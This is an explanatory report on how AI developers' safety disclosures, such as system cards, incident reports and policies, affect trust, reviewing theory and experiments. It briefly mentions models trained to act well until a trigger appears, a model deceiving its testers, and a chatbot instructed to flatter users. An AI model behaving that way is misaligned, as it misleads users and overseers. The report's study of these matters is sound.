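# How AI developers' safety disclosures affect the trust of informed and uninformed audiences

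## What trust, disclosure and prior knowledge mean here

Companies that build large AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish research papers, test results, accounts of failures, policies and promises about the safety of those systems. Some of this material serves other researchers and some satisfies regulators, but it is also partly meant to persuade outsiders that the company deserves trust. A security specialist can read a long test report and judge whether the tests were any good, while most people only hear on the news that the report exists. Few researchers have directly studied whether the same publication changes both audiences' trust in the same direction. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related subjects, opinion surveys, and reactions to particular disclosures.

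A safety disclosure is anything a developer publishes about the safety of its systems or of its own conduct. The main kinds differ in how easily an outsider can check them.

- Research. In January 2024 a team at Anthropic published a paper on models it had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Other laboratories can repeat work like this on models of their own.
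- Test results. These mostly appear in a system card (or model card), the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for its model Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is an example. Outsiders with access to the model can rerun some of the tests, though rarely all.
- Incident reports. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign whose operators had used its Claude models. The evidence for such an account sits largely with the developer.
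- Policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, ties the safeguards around a model to how dangerous its abilities are. Anyone can read it; whether the company follows it is harder to see.
- Promises. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release. Only later conduct can settle whether they meant it.

An informed audience can judge the content of a safety disclosure. An uninformed audience learns that the disclosure happened but cannot judge its content. Whether readers are informed depends on the topic, so a specialist in network intrusion may be no better than anyone else at judging a chapter on biological weapons.

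### What it is to trust a developer

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control the party. Much later research uses this definition.

This leaves out some things that people loosely count as trust, such as using a product or finding someone predictable. People cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative, or when somebody else will punish bad behaviour, so an office worker who uses a chatbot because her employer bought it has revealed little about whether she trusts the company behind it. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, and whose staff are less willing to bring him bad news because they can predict how he will react.

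Trust depends in turn on perceived trustworthiness, which they divide into three judgements. Competence, which they call ability, covers the skills that matter in a given domain, such as being able to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Benevolence is the belief that the company wants to do good to the person judging it, apart from any profit motive. Honesty, which they call integrity, is the belief that the company keeps to principles that person finds acceptable. People infer honesty from the company's past consistency, credible third-party reports, and whether its actions match its words.

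These judgements can change independently, and safety disclosures can readily move them in opposite directions. If a developer publishes a test in which its model deceived the testers, a reader may conclude that the company is more honest than she had thought but less in control of its product. A single survey question about "trust" would combine the two changes and could easily show no effect.

People also differ in how readily they trust strangers, and Mayer and colleagues propose that this disposition sets their level of trust before they know anything about the particular party. They expect judgements of integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because evidence of benevolence takes time to build up. For someone who has barely heard of a developer, honesty would therefore be the most important judgement in a first disclosure. This extrapolates from a model of one person trusting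 another inside an organisation, and the public's relation to a company it will never meet is rather different.

### More trust and better trust

Developers presumably want more trust, but a more useful aim for everyone else is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how trustworthy the developer is. The idea comes from engineering. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people rely on machines such as autopilots, and defined calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the machine's abilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected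 automated controllers and lost their benefits.

A disclosure can therefore lower a reader's trust while making it more accurate. Suppose a developer deserves a trust score of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. An enthusiast who trusts it at 80 reads that its latest model failed a safety test and drops to 55, which cuts her error from 30 points to 5. A sceptic who started at 20 takes the developer's candour as a good sign and rises to 45. Their average is 50 both before and after, so a survey that reported only the average would show no effect, even though both readers' trust became more accurate.

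Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person distinguishes better systems from worse ones when deciding how much to trust them. Someone who gives every AI company four out of ten for trust has poor resolution, even if four is about right for the industry. Disclosures could improve resolution, provided they differ between companies in ways readers notice.

Trust calibration is harder to assess for companies than for machines. Engineers can measure how often an autopilot fails, but there is no agreed measure of how trustworthy an AI developer is, so claims that a disclosure improved calibration nearly always rest on someone's judgement of how much trust the developer deserved.

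### Weighing arguments and reading cues

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) offers one explanation of why prior knowledge matters. It describes two routes by which a message changes attitudes. On the central route, people scrutinise the arguments and relate them to what they already know, which the model calls elaboration. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues such as an expert source, an attractive speaker or the number of points. People take the central route only if they have both the motivation and the ability to scrutinise the arguments, and their ability depends partly on their knowledge of the topic. The routes are two ends of a scale, so cues matter more as scrutiny falls.

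A specialist reading a system card will ask how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave and what they left out. A reader without her knowledge may notice that the document is long, that its tone is sober and that a government institute took part. Petty and Cacioppo also mention that people may believe a source because it seems to argue against its own interests, a cue that matters a good deal for AI. They class this cue as peripheral because the reader still has not examined the arguments. A company that publishes an unflattering test result could therefore gain trust from people who don't know whether the test meant anything.

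The model also predicts that attitudes formed by scrutiny last longer and resist counter-arguments better than those formed from cues. If so, the trust an uninformed audience gains from a disclosure should be easier to lose after bad news.

Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased scrutiny, in which what a person already knows makes it easier to support one side. Specialists have more material for finding fault with a report from a company they think reckless, or for excusing one from a company they admire. Experts also skim when they are busy. Petty and Cacioppo's model fits trust imperfectly, because in it the credibility of the source mostly influences whether people accept a message, whereas here that credibility is what changes.

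Uninformed readers can rely on informed readers instead of on tone and length. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, take this lesson from computer security, where researchers look for weaknesses in systems and publish them, usually after giving the maker time to fix them. The average person benefits from this scrutiny without understanding encryption. But Hall and colleagues cite the caveat that open-source code is more secure only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

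The public may not trust a technology even when experts agree that it is safe. An opinion article in the online magazine IPS Journal gives the example of genetically modified food. About 88% of scientists in one survey regarded it as safe, but the share of Americans who thought so fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. According to the article, most people cannot evaluate the evidence, for food or for AI, so they rely largely on their confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate a technology.

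### What would a careless developer have published?

The Bayesian account treats a disclosure as evidence and does not assume that anyone reads carelessly. It applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The disclosure's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely a careful developer is to publish it than a careless one.

Take a reader who gives a developer a 40% chance of being careful. The developer promises to test its next model for dangerous abilities, and careful developers make that promise 90% of the time. Write *r* for how often careless developers make it too. The reader's new estimate is

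P(careful, given the promise) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × *r*)

A reader who follows the industry knows that *r* is 80%, because the promise is easy to make and a company looks bad without it. Her estimate becomes 0.36 / 0.84, or about 43%, so the promise has barely changed it. Another reader thinks careless developers seldom make such promises and puts *r* at 30%. His estimate becomes 0.36 / 0.54, or about 67%.

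Both people read the same words with the same attention and reasoned correctly. They differ only in what they think careless companies do. The same calculation applies when a company makes no promise, so silence is also evidence. The figures here are invented, and the better-informed reader judges more accurately only because her 80% estimate is correct. A cynic who assumed 80% in an industry where the true figure was 30% would trust too little.

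The Bayesian account and Petty and Cacioppo's persuasion model predict different responses to a thorough, accurate and well-argued disclosure. On the persuasion model, its good arguments should impress a knowledgeable reader, whereas on the Bayesian account they should not change her estimate of the company if careless developers would have published something just as good.

### Costly signals and safetywashing

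A promise is better evidence when careless developers would lose more by making it. An act with that property is a costly signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines the term slightly differently, as a statement or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it fails to follow through. The report lists four mechanisms. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, for instance to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for instance in testing facilities. It can take on costs that come in instalments later, such as continued verification of its systems. Or it can spend up front on something that may earn back its cost, such as a more interpretable model.

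An expensive safety measure is weak evidence that a company is careful, because a rich and careless company can also build a testing facility. The signal works if the careless company would not think the facility worth the money. Tying hands has a further limitation, because a company suffers for breaking a promise only if somebody notices and minds, and often only an informed audience would notice.

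Suppose the developer in the example also lets an outside body test its model and publish whatever it finds. (Testing or review of this kind is called third-party evaluation.) Assume that half of careful developers would agree to this, but only 5% of careless ones. The reader who knows the industry also knows these rates. The other reader does not realise how unwelcome such a test is to a company with something to hide, and again assumes that 30% of careless developers would accept it.

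| What the developer does | Estimate of the reader who knows the industry | Estimate of the reader who assumes 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the cheap promise | 40% → 43% | 40% → 67% |
| Accepts the open test | 40% → 87% | 40% → 53% |

A promise that is easy to make raises trust more among uninformed readers than informed ones, while the reverse is true of an act that requires a sacrifice from the developer. So there is no reason to expect that knowledge always makes people harder to impress. The two groups' responses should differ less when anyone can see the sacrifice, as with a cancelled product launch.

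The situation in the top row of the table also encourages safetywashing. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies present themselves as better for the environment than they are. Scholl argued that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to misrepresent their projects as helpful to it. Forum writers soon used the word for misleading people about how much a company prioritizes safety.

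Work can have some value and still count as safetywashing. Scholl granted that greenwashing often does some good, and that some of the people behind the hotel signs about reusing towels sincerely care. Forum users also raised cases in which nobody lies, because researchers' judgement has drifted towards conclusions that suit their employer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought the word into technical research in *Safetywashing*, where they asked whether the field's safety benchmarks measure progress on safety at all.

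If safetywashing spreads, it harms honest developers too. In *The responsibility to inform*, a study of how AI companies communicate, Xu and Dong (2026) apply the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which trust in the whole market can collapse when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. In the example, each careless developer that learns to make the promise pushes *r* up towards 90%, and at 90% the promise gives no information about any developer.

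### How researchers measure trust

Experiments offer the best evidence that a disclosure caused a change, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. Xu and Dong invented a company, BrightPathAI, and showed 270 people in the United States and 275 in China one of two blog posts. One post gave data sources, known limitations and ways to appeal, while the other used vague promotional language. An invented company has no reputation to affect the comparison, but this also makes it unlike OpenAI. Xu and Dong measured readiness to use the company's product, which is not the same as trust. They also tested people's knowledge of AI with ten true-or-false questions, but used the scores only as a control. To find out whether knowledge changes the effect of a disclosure, researchers have to treat it as a moderator and compare the effect among people who know more and people who know less,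 as researchers did in a Dutch experiment on air-quality policy.

Surveys measure public attitudes and how they change over time. The polling organisation Pew, quoted in the IPS Journal article, found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. Surveys with a good sample can describe a whole population, but they cannot show which of the many events in between caused the change. The wording of the questions also matters, because concern about AI in general is not distrust of a particular developer. Surveys that ask people to rate their own knowledge partly measure confidence.

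Expert scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit), collect the grades that a panel of specialists gives each company. These grades are informed judgements of trustworthiness against stated criteria. However, the panels are small, the organiser picks their members, and grading a company's published policies is quite different from being willing to rely on the company.

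Published reactions, such as blog posts, social media threads and remarks to journalists, appear within hours and are often the only evidence about a particular disclosure. They show which claims informed readers checked and what objections they raised. But people who comment publicly probably hold stronger views than those who keep quiet. Security researchers could publish a hundred angry posts about a disclosure that most of their profession cared little about, so published reactions do not measure an audience's trust.

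## The Dutch air-quality experiment: transparency tested by prior knowledge

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2014), in *The Effects of Transparency on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Government Organization*, ran one of the few direct tests of whether prior knowledge changes the effect of transparency on trust. They showed residents of a Dutch city web pages about its air pollution, then asked the residents what they thought of the municipality. Based on the elaboration likelihood model, the two-route theory of persuasion, they expected knowledgeable people to react less than others, because such people would learn little from the pages and already had an opinion.

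The researchers emailed the 3,000 members of the city's online opinion panel, and 985 responded. This analysis covers 570 of them, because the rest saw pages that belonged to a different analysis. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group went straight to the questionnaire without seeing a web page. The other two groups read the same introduction to air pollution, followed by a map with readings from three measuring stations. One group saw the "explained page," where the readings were at most an hour old and text and pictures explained what they meant. The other saw the "bare page," where the readings dated from 2006, four years earlier, and had no explanation.

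Both pages showed clean air. The stations exist, but the researchers invented the readings, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated.

People rated the municipality's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales. Before seeing the pages, they had also rated their own knowledge by saying how much they felt they knew about the city's measures against air pollution and how closely they followed local news about it. Four other questions measured their general trust in government. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer then split the sample into low and high groups at the midpoints of the knowledge and general trust scales.

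### Whose ratings changed

Across the whole sample, neither page significantly increased trust. People who saw the explained page rated the municipality as more competent than people who saw the bare page did, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, which saw no page. Ratings of benevolence and honesty did not change measurably.

Among people with high knowledge, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer found no significant effect on any of the three judgements, whatever their general trust in government.

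Competence ratings did differ among people with low knowledge and high general trust. This group rated the municipality 3.47 after the explained page, 3.41 after no page and 3.18 after the bare page. Explaining the figures well barely raised the rating, while publishing old figures without explanation lowered it by about a quarter of a point.

The results for people with low knowledge and low general trust are harder to interpret. For competence, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer report 3.06 for the explained page and 2.87 for the control group, yet describe this as no gain, presumably because the difference of 0.19 was not significant. For benevolence, the explained page scored 3.44 and the other two groups 3.05 and 2.91, but they do not specify which of these was the control group. The gain over the control group was therefore at least 0.39 points, but in their discussion they claim significance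 only for the comparison with 2.91. If that was the score for the bare page, they have shown that an explained page scores higher than a bare one, but have less evidence that it scores higher than no page.

In a later summary for general readers in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016) report that the bare page lowered perceived competence in both low-knowledge groups, while the explained page raised perceived benevolence only among those who distrusted government.

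That last result contradicted their prediction that distrustful people would dismiss good news from the government as a lie. Their explanation is that people who trust government take openness for granted, so it can only disappoint them, while it pleasantly surprises distrustful people. Another possible reason is that the trusting group already rated the municipality's benevolence highly, so its ratings had less room to rise.

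### Did knowledge make the difference?

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer conclude that prior knowledge weakens the effect of transparency, because they found effects in the low-knowledge groups and none in the high-knowledge groups. This doesn't follow, because a page can have nearly the same effect on two groups even when that effect is statistically significant in only one. To show that knowledge changes the effect, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects, called an interaction.

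The competence result makes a good example. The degrees of freedom in the paper's tests imply about 188 people with low knowledge and high general trust, and about 189 with high knowledge. Divided over three conditions, that is roughly 63 people per condition in each group. The paper's text gives no standard deviations, so assume that ratings had one of 0.7 points. The standard error of the difference between the two pages, within either group, is then

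0.7 × √(1/63 + 1/63) ≈ 0.125

Among the people with low knowledge, the explained page beat the bare page by 0.29 points. That is 2.3 standard errors, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96. Now suppose that it also beat the bare page among people with high knowledge, but by 0.15 points. That is only 1.2 standard errors, so the researchers would report no significant effect. But the two effects differ by just 0.14 points, and the standard error of the difference between them is larger than that of either one:

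√(0.125² + 0.125²) ≈ 0.176

A difference of 0.14 is 0.8 standard errors, which is no evidence that knowledge mattered. Even if the explained page had no advantage whatsoever among knowledgeable people, the difference of 0.29 would be 1.6 standard errors and would still miss the threshold. (It would pass if the true standard deviation were below about 0.59.)

The sample is also too small for the null result among knowledgeable people to support Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer's statement that transparency has no effect at all on people with high knowledge. They divided these 189 people again by general trust. If the halves were about equal, each page had about 32 readers in each half, and the standard error within a half was about 0.176. An effect of 0.29 points, the same as in the low-knowledge group, would then have reached significance only about 38% of the time.

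The evidence for the benevolence result is somewhat stronger. There were about 144 people with low knowledge and low general trust, or 48 per condition. On the same assumptions, the difference between the effect on this group and the effect on all the knowledgeable people has a standard error of 0.19. If the knowledgeable people's views did not change at all, a gain of 0.39 in this group would just pass the threshold and a gain of 0.53 would pass comfortably. But low knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, since people with low knowledge and high general trust did not change their view of the municipality's benevolence either.

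The usual way to run the test is to put everybody into one regression:

trust = *a* + *b* × page + *c* × knowledge + *d* × (page × knowledge)

Here *d* is how much the page's effect changes with each extra point of knowledge, and the researchers would test whether *d* differs from zero. This also avoids splitting a five-point scale in half, which treats someone at 2.5 as the same as someone at 1 and quite different from someone at 3.5.

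Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer checked for interactions with background variables such as gender, age, education and political preference, and found none. For knowledge and general trust, they ran a separate analysis in each of the four groups. They do not report an interaction test for knowledge, although they present the knowledge results under the heading of interaction effects.

Testing many groups separately also makes false positives more likely. Four groups, three judgements and three pairs of conditions make 36 comparisons, of which about two would be significant by chance if the pages had no effect. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer guarded against this by first testing all three judgements together within each group. The result was significant in both low-knowledge groups (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004), so the pages probably did affect people with low knowledge, but the evidence that they affected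 these people more than others is much weaker.

### What the pages varied, and for whom

The explained page was more open than the bare page, but it also told readers that the air was clean. Many readers of the bare page could not have known this, because it gave a number without a scale. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer noticed this problem and asked people whether the information was positive about the municipality. The two groups differed much more in how recent and clear they found the page than in how positive they found it, and the researchers took this as evidence that people had responded to transparency. But the difference in how positive they found it was also significant, so some of the effect may be a response to good news.

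The pages also had little to offer an expert. Someone who follows the city's air-quality policy probably knows roughly how clean the air is, and a friendly colour scheme wouldn't tell them more. If knowledgeable people did react less, it could be because knowledge makes people hard to persuade, or because the pages contained nothing that would persuade them. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer partly concede the second possibility when they suggest that such people might need more extensive and detailed information.

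The high-knowledge group may not have been able to judge the content anyway. Participants rated their own knowledge, and one of the two questions was about following the news, which measures interest as much as knowledge. A resident who reads every article about traffic fumes may have no idea whether a given concentration of nitrogen dioxide is dangerous. The experiment compared people who felt informed with people who did not, which is quite different from comparing informed and uninformed audiences as this report uses those terms.

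The sample was also unrepresentative. About 75% of participants had higher education, compared with 27% of the Dutch population, and about 70% favoured left-leaning liberal parties, compared with 44% of voters in the 2010 election. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the pages fair. But the "low knowledge" group consisted largely of educated people who volunteer for municipal surveys, and less educated people might respond differently.

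### When the news was bad

Everyone in the 2014 analysis saw good news, whereas many of the AI disclosures that attract attention are unflattering. In *Linking transparency, knowledge and citizen trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2012) also tested bad news. He showed the same kind of pages to 658 members of an opinion panel in Utrecht, and half of them read that the air was heavily polluted. The two papers report identical checks on their random assignment, so they very probably analyse overlapping participants from a single experiment, and their agreement should not count as a replication.

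He expected a clear report of bad air to make the municipality look less competent and less benevolent, but more honest. However, whether the air was clean or polluted had no significant effect on any of the three judgements. This may be partly because visitors to the bare pages could not tell good air from bad. But visitors to the explained pages could, and there was no sign that bad news hurt the municipality among them either.

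People who saw the explained pages felt better informed, rating their knowledge after the visit at 3.17 on average, against 2.59 for the bare pages. People who felt better informed also rated the municipality as more competent and more benevolent, whether or not the news was good. The 2012 paper treats the knowledge people gain from a page as a mediator, a step by which the page might produce trust, whereas the 2014 paper treats prior knowledge as a moderator. The evidence for that step is only a correlation, because Grimmelikhuijsen could not randomly assign how informed people felt, as he did the pages. People who already liked the municipality may have read its page more carefully and so felt better informed.

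In the 2012 paper, transparency accounted for 1.1% of the variation in perceived competence, felt knowledge for 4.0%, and general trust in government for 24.5%. Neither transparency nor knowledge had a significant effect on perceived honesty, while general trust accounted for 33.4% of the variation. Participants reported their general trust after seeing the pages, though the study found no sign that the pages had changed it. So readers' general view of government mattered far more than what they read on one web page.

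### Other experiments on open government

Disclosure had a less favourable effect in *Transparency of public decision-making*, a 2010 experiment that compared people who saw a local council's full minutes online, people who saw restricted information about them, and people who saw nothing. Those who received more information thought the council was less competent than those who received none did. A plausible explanation is that minutes show how messily politicians reach decisions, whereas an air-quality map shows only a result. If so, the kind of information an organisation discloses may matter more than the amount.

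In a 2009 experiment, *Does transparent government agencies strengthen trust?*, three groups of volunteers received different amounts of information about a government agency. This affected how benevolent and honest they judged the agency to be, but not how competent. Each of the three judgements has therefore changed in at least one of these studies, but not consistently from one study to the next.

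The best evidence that disclosure can raise trust comes from research on regulators. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,546 people representative of Dutch adults. Each person read about the regulator of financial markets, health care or schools. The control group read general information about the agency. The others also read about its decision to punish an offender or let it off, and some versions explained how or why the agency had decided. Learning about the decision raised trust in the health and education inspectorates, but not significantly in the financial regulator. The education inspectorate was the only agency for which giving reasons raised trust more than other kinds of openness. This control group is better than the one in the air-quality experiment, because everyone read something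 about the agency and only the disclosure varied.

In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) tested the idea that people may value the right to see information more than anything they find by looking, which they call latent transparency. In two survey experiments on open access to government information, the effects on trust were null or slightly negative. This is slight evidence against the hope that an uninformed audience will trust an organisation more because it knows that others could inspect it. However, a right that nobody is seen to use may be less reassuring than an inspection that someone has carried out.

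Grimmelikhuijsen's dissertation, *Transparency and trust* (2012), compares transparency to a hygiene factor, meaning that its presence does not raise trust, but people who find it inadequate may trust an organisation less. The ratings of 3.47, 3.41 and 3.18 fit this idea rather well. The benevolence result and the later study of regulators fit it less well because trust rose in both, so the idea is better treated as a common pattern than as a rule.

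### From a city government to a company

Some of this probably applies to AI developers. A stale or incomprehensible report would probably make a company look incompetent, just as it would a municipality. Existing attitudes probably matter too, so a dislike of technology companies is likely to affect how someone reads a safety report. Explanation may also matter more than access for software, as well as for air-quality data. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports experiments on automated government decisions in which explaining an algorithm had a stronger effect on trust than making it accessible, though the effects varied with the kind of decision. Explanations also partly affected trust in the human official who made the decision, which suggests that openness about a system can change how people see those responsible for it.

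Other findings depend on the publisher being a municipality. Dutch law requires large municipalities to report on their air quality every year, so residents can infer little about a municipality's motives from the fact that it publishes. An AI developer often chooses whether to publish and what to include, so its decision to publish could reveal more about its intentions. Benevolence also means something different for a company with investors and competitors. Distrustful residents may be pleasantly surprised that their city explains its air quality, whereas distrustful customers may assume that a company's disclosure is meant to sell them a product.

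Utrecht's residents already had experience of their municipality, for example as taxpayers, whereas many people have hardly any settled view of a particular AI company. A company's first disclosure could therefore change their views more than one web page changed those of Utrecht's residents. However, the experiment's participants were told to read the page, and the public won't be told to read a system card. Most people will learn about it from a journalist's account, and the developer doesn't control how clear that account is.

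The finding about knowledgeable people is the riskiest to apply to AI safety disclosures. Even if it is correct, it concerns interested residents who saw a clean-air reading that told them little they didn't already know. A safety disclosure can contain test results that no outside specialist has seen. A specialist who finds the tests careless then has a reason to trust the developer less, which a lay reader does not have.

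## Experiments on AI companies, AI news and warning labels

The most direct test of whether openness makes people trust an AI company comes from Singapore. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people to grade imaginary companies based on five short statements about the company's benevolence, the standards it follows, the quality of its training data, the reliability of its technology and its transparency. Each trait had three levels, which makes 243 possible companies.

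Nobody can grade 243 companies with much care, so the researchers divided them into nine sets of 27 and gave each participant one set. Participants first graded 13 other companies, without knowing that this was practice. Each person therefore graded 40 companies, but the main analysis uses only the 27 from their set, for a total of 16,200 grades. The participants came from Telegram groups that recruit people for experiments. Their average age was 32, and two thirds had tertiary education.

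The statement about transparency was that the company "provides full explanations", "provides selective explanations" or "provides no explanations" of how its AI technology works. The table shows how much each level raised the grade compared with the lowest level of the same trait.

| Trait | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | No explanations | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
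| Benevolence | Does not envision benefits to society, ignores customer feedback | Envisions benefits, ignores feedback: +0.69 | Envisions benefits, uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Its own | National industry standards: +0.47 | International industry standards: +0.62 |
| Data quality | A little public data | A lot of public data: +0.43 | A little data designed for the task: +0.02 (not significant) |
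| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also in certain complex ones: +0.12 | Also in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

In Prissé and colleagues' model, a company with the lowest level of every attribute gets a grade of 2.87, and full explanations alone would raise it to 4.68. They do not state the range of the grading scale, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison with each other.

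In a second stage, people chose which of two companies they trusted more. Both companies were middling except that each excelled at a different trait. People chose the company with full explanations in 72% of its pairings and the company with the most versatile technology in 38%.

### What "transparency" meant to the participants

Participants read one sentence saying that explanations existed, but they never saw one and weren't told who could read them or whether they made sense. Prissé and colleagues infer that people value explanations they might not understand, perhaps because they expect others to evaluate the technology for them. That is possible, but Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested whether people trust a government more for having the right to inspect it. A simpler interpretation is that participants may have preferred "full" to "none" because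 it sounds better, especially as they were grading 40 nearly identical lists.

The participants also had no reason to doubt what they read, because the researchers told them as a fact that a company gave full explanations. A real developer makes this claim about itself, and a lay reader of a system card can't tell what the developer left out. The participants therefore didn't have to consider whether a careless company would have published the same thing, which is the most important question on the Bayesian account. They also saw no bad news, such as a failed test, because the explanations had no content. And the explanations were about how the technology works, so a company could provide them in full without mentioning whether anyone had checked if its model helps people build weapons.

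The wording also affects the ranking of the traits. Transparency ranged from none to complete, but reliability ranged only from acceptable to very good, because even the least reliable company's technology worked in standard environments. Reliability would probably have mattered far more if the lowest level had described a product that regularly fails. Its small effect is therefore poor evidence that people do not care whether AI works.

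Real safety disclosures are closest to the middle level, selective explanations, which raised trust about half as much as full ones. Selective explanations helped a little less when the technology was moderately reliable, and Prissé and colleagues suggest this is because some participants suspected a selective company of hiding something. But the reduction was 0.21, compared with a gain of 1.04 in the same model. For a similar result involving training data, they report one sign in the text and the opposite sign in the table.

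They also quizzed people about AI, but used the scores as controls rather than as a moderator. People who did better on one of the quizzes gave all companies slightly higher grades, by about 0.15 per correct answer, but this doesn't show whether transparency affected their grades more or less than other people's. The dataset is public, so anyone could run that interaction test, which was also missing from the Dutch air-quality experiment.

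### AI news compared with other science news

Most people hear more about what AI can do than about how developers test it. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) studied how news about AI's capabilities affects trust, using 1,491 US adults from a nationally representative panel. About half read three short extracts about AI, covering the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and romance with chatbots such as Replika. The others read about non-AI advances in the same fields: how babies learn language through rhythm, an mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each extract, participants rated how much they trusted the advance.

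People trusted the AI advance less in every field. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. (The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.)

Nikolova and Angrisani had no group that read nothing, so their study can't show that learning about AI lowers trust. The extract on cancer detection may well have raised trust in medical AI, but by less than the other extract raised trust in mRNA treatments. The extracts also differ in more than whether they involve AI. Somebody who distrusts Replika, a product, may think that dating a chatbot is a bad idea, while somebody who distrusts the research finding on oxytocin's role in love presumably doubts that it is true. The gap of 1.22 between these two may therefore have little to do with AI itself.

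Nikolova and Angrisani looked at prior knowledge. Before the extracts, people rated their own awareness of developments on a scale from very limited to expert. They report in a footnote that these ratings made no difference to the gap in any field, but they don't give the results. This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter.

People in the AI group rated their awareness of AI and people in the science group rated their awareness of science, so the test compares people who follow different subjects. Only 10 of the 744 people in the AI group called themselves experts, while three quarters chose one of the two lowest of the five levels. Education served only as a control, and the paper does not report whether the gap differed between graduates and others. Women showed a larger gap than men in all three fields.

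How well people felt they understood the advance explained little of the gap. Excitement, fear and the expected benefit to society explained more, in proportions that varied by field. This is mildly discouraging for developers who hope that clearer explanations will win people over. However, the analysis relies on correlations between ratings that each person gave at the same time. The ratings also concerned the advance itself, and someone may trust a cancer test without trusting the company that sells it.

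### A warning label on a flattering chatbot

A warning label discloses a product's flaw to people while they use it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

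Some participants saw no label, and some saw a banner with a notice that the chatbot was AI and not human. Others saw a banner with a short warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The rest saw a long warning, which added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Ibrahim and colleagues report the results as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations:

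*d* = (average with the label − average without it) / standard deviation

If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the study's scale from 0 to 7, a *d* of −0.18 is a drop of 0.27 points. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, about 57% of people who saw the label trusted the chatbot less than the average person who saw none, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small.

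| Outcome | Short warning | Long warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

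The plain notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings lowered trust, and moral trust (roughly, whether the chatbot is honest and means well) fell more than performance trust (whether it is competent). The chatbot was sycophantic, so this probably made people's trust better calibrated. But nobody used a non-sycophantic chatbot with the same warning, so the warnings may lower trust in any chatbot.

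Ibrahim and colleagues report that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. The evidence that its influence stayed the same is weaker than their title suggests. They decided in advance to accept a null result only if the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair the conflict, the interval extends to 0.17 with the short warning and 0.09 with the long one, so only the long warning's effect on repair meets their standard. The warnings may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

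If the gap is real, it may be because flattery works through feelings. The warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and those feelings may have persuaded them they were right. People may also accept that flattery biases others but doubt that it biases them.

### Why stated trust and reliance can come apart

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that human-factors researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. Trust is only one cause of reliance. People also rely on a source because checking it takes too long or because they like the answer, and reading a warning removes neither reason.

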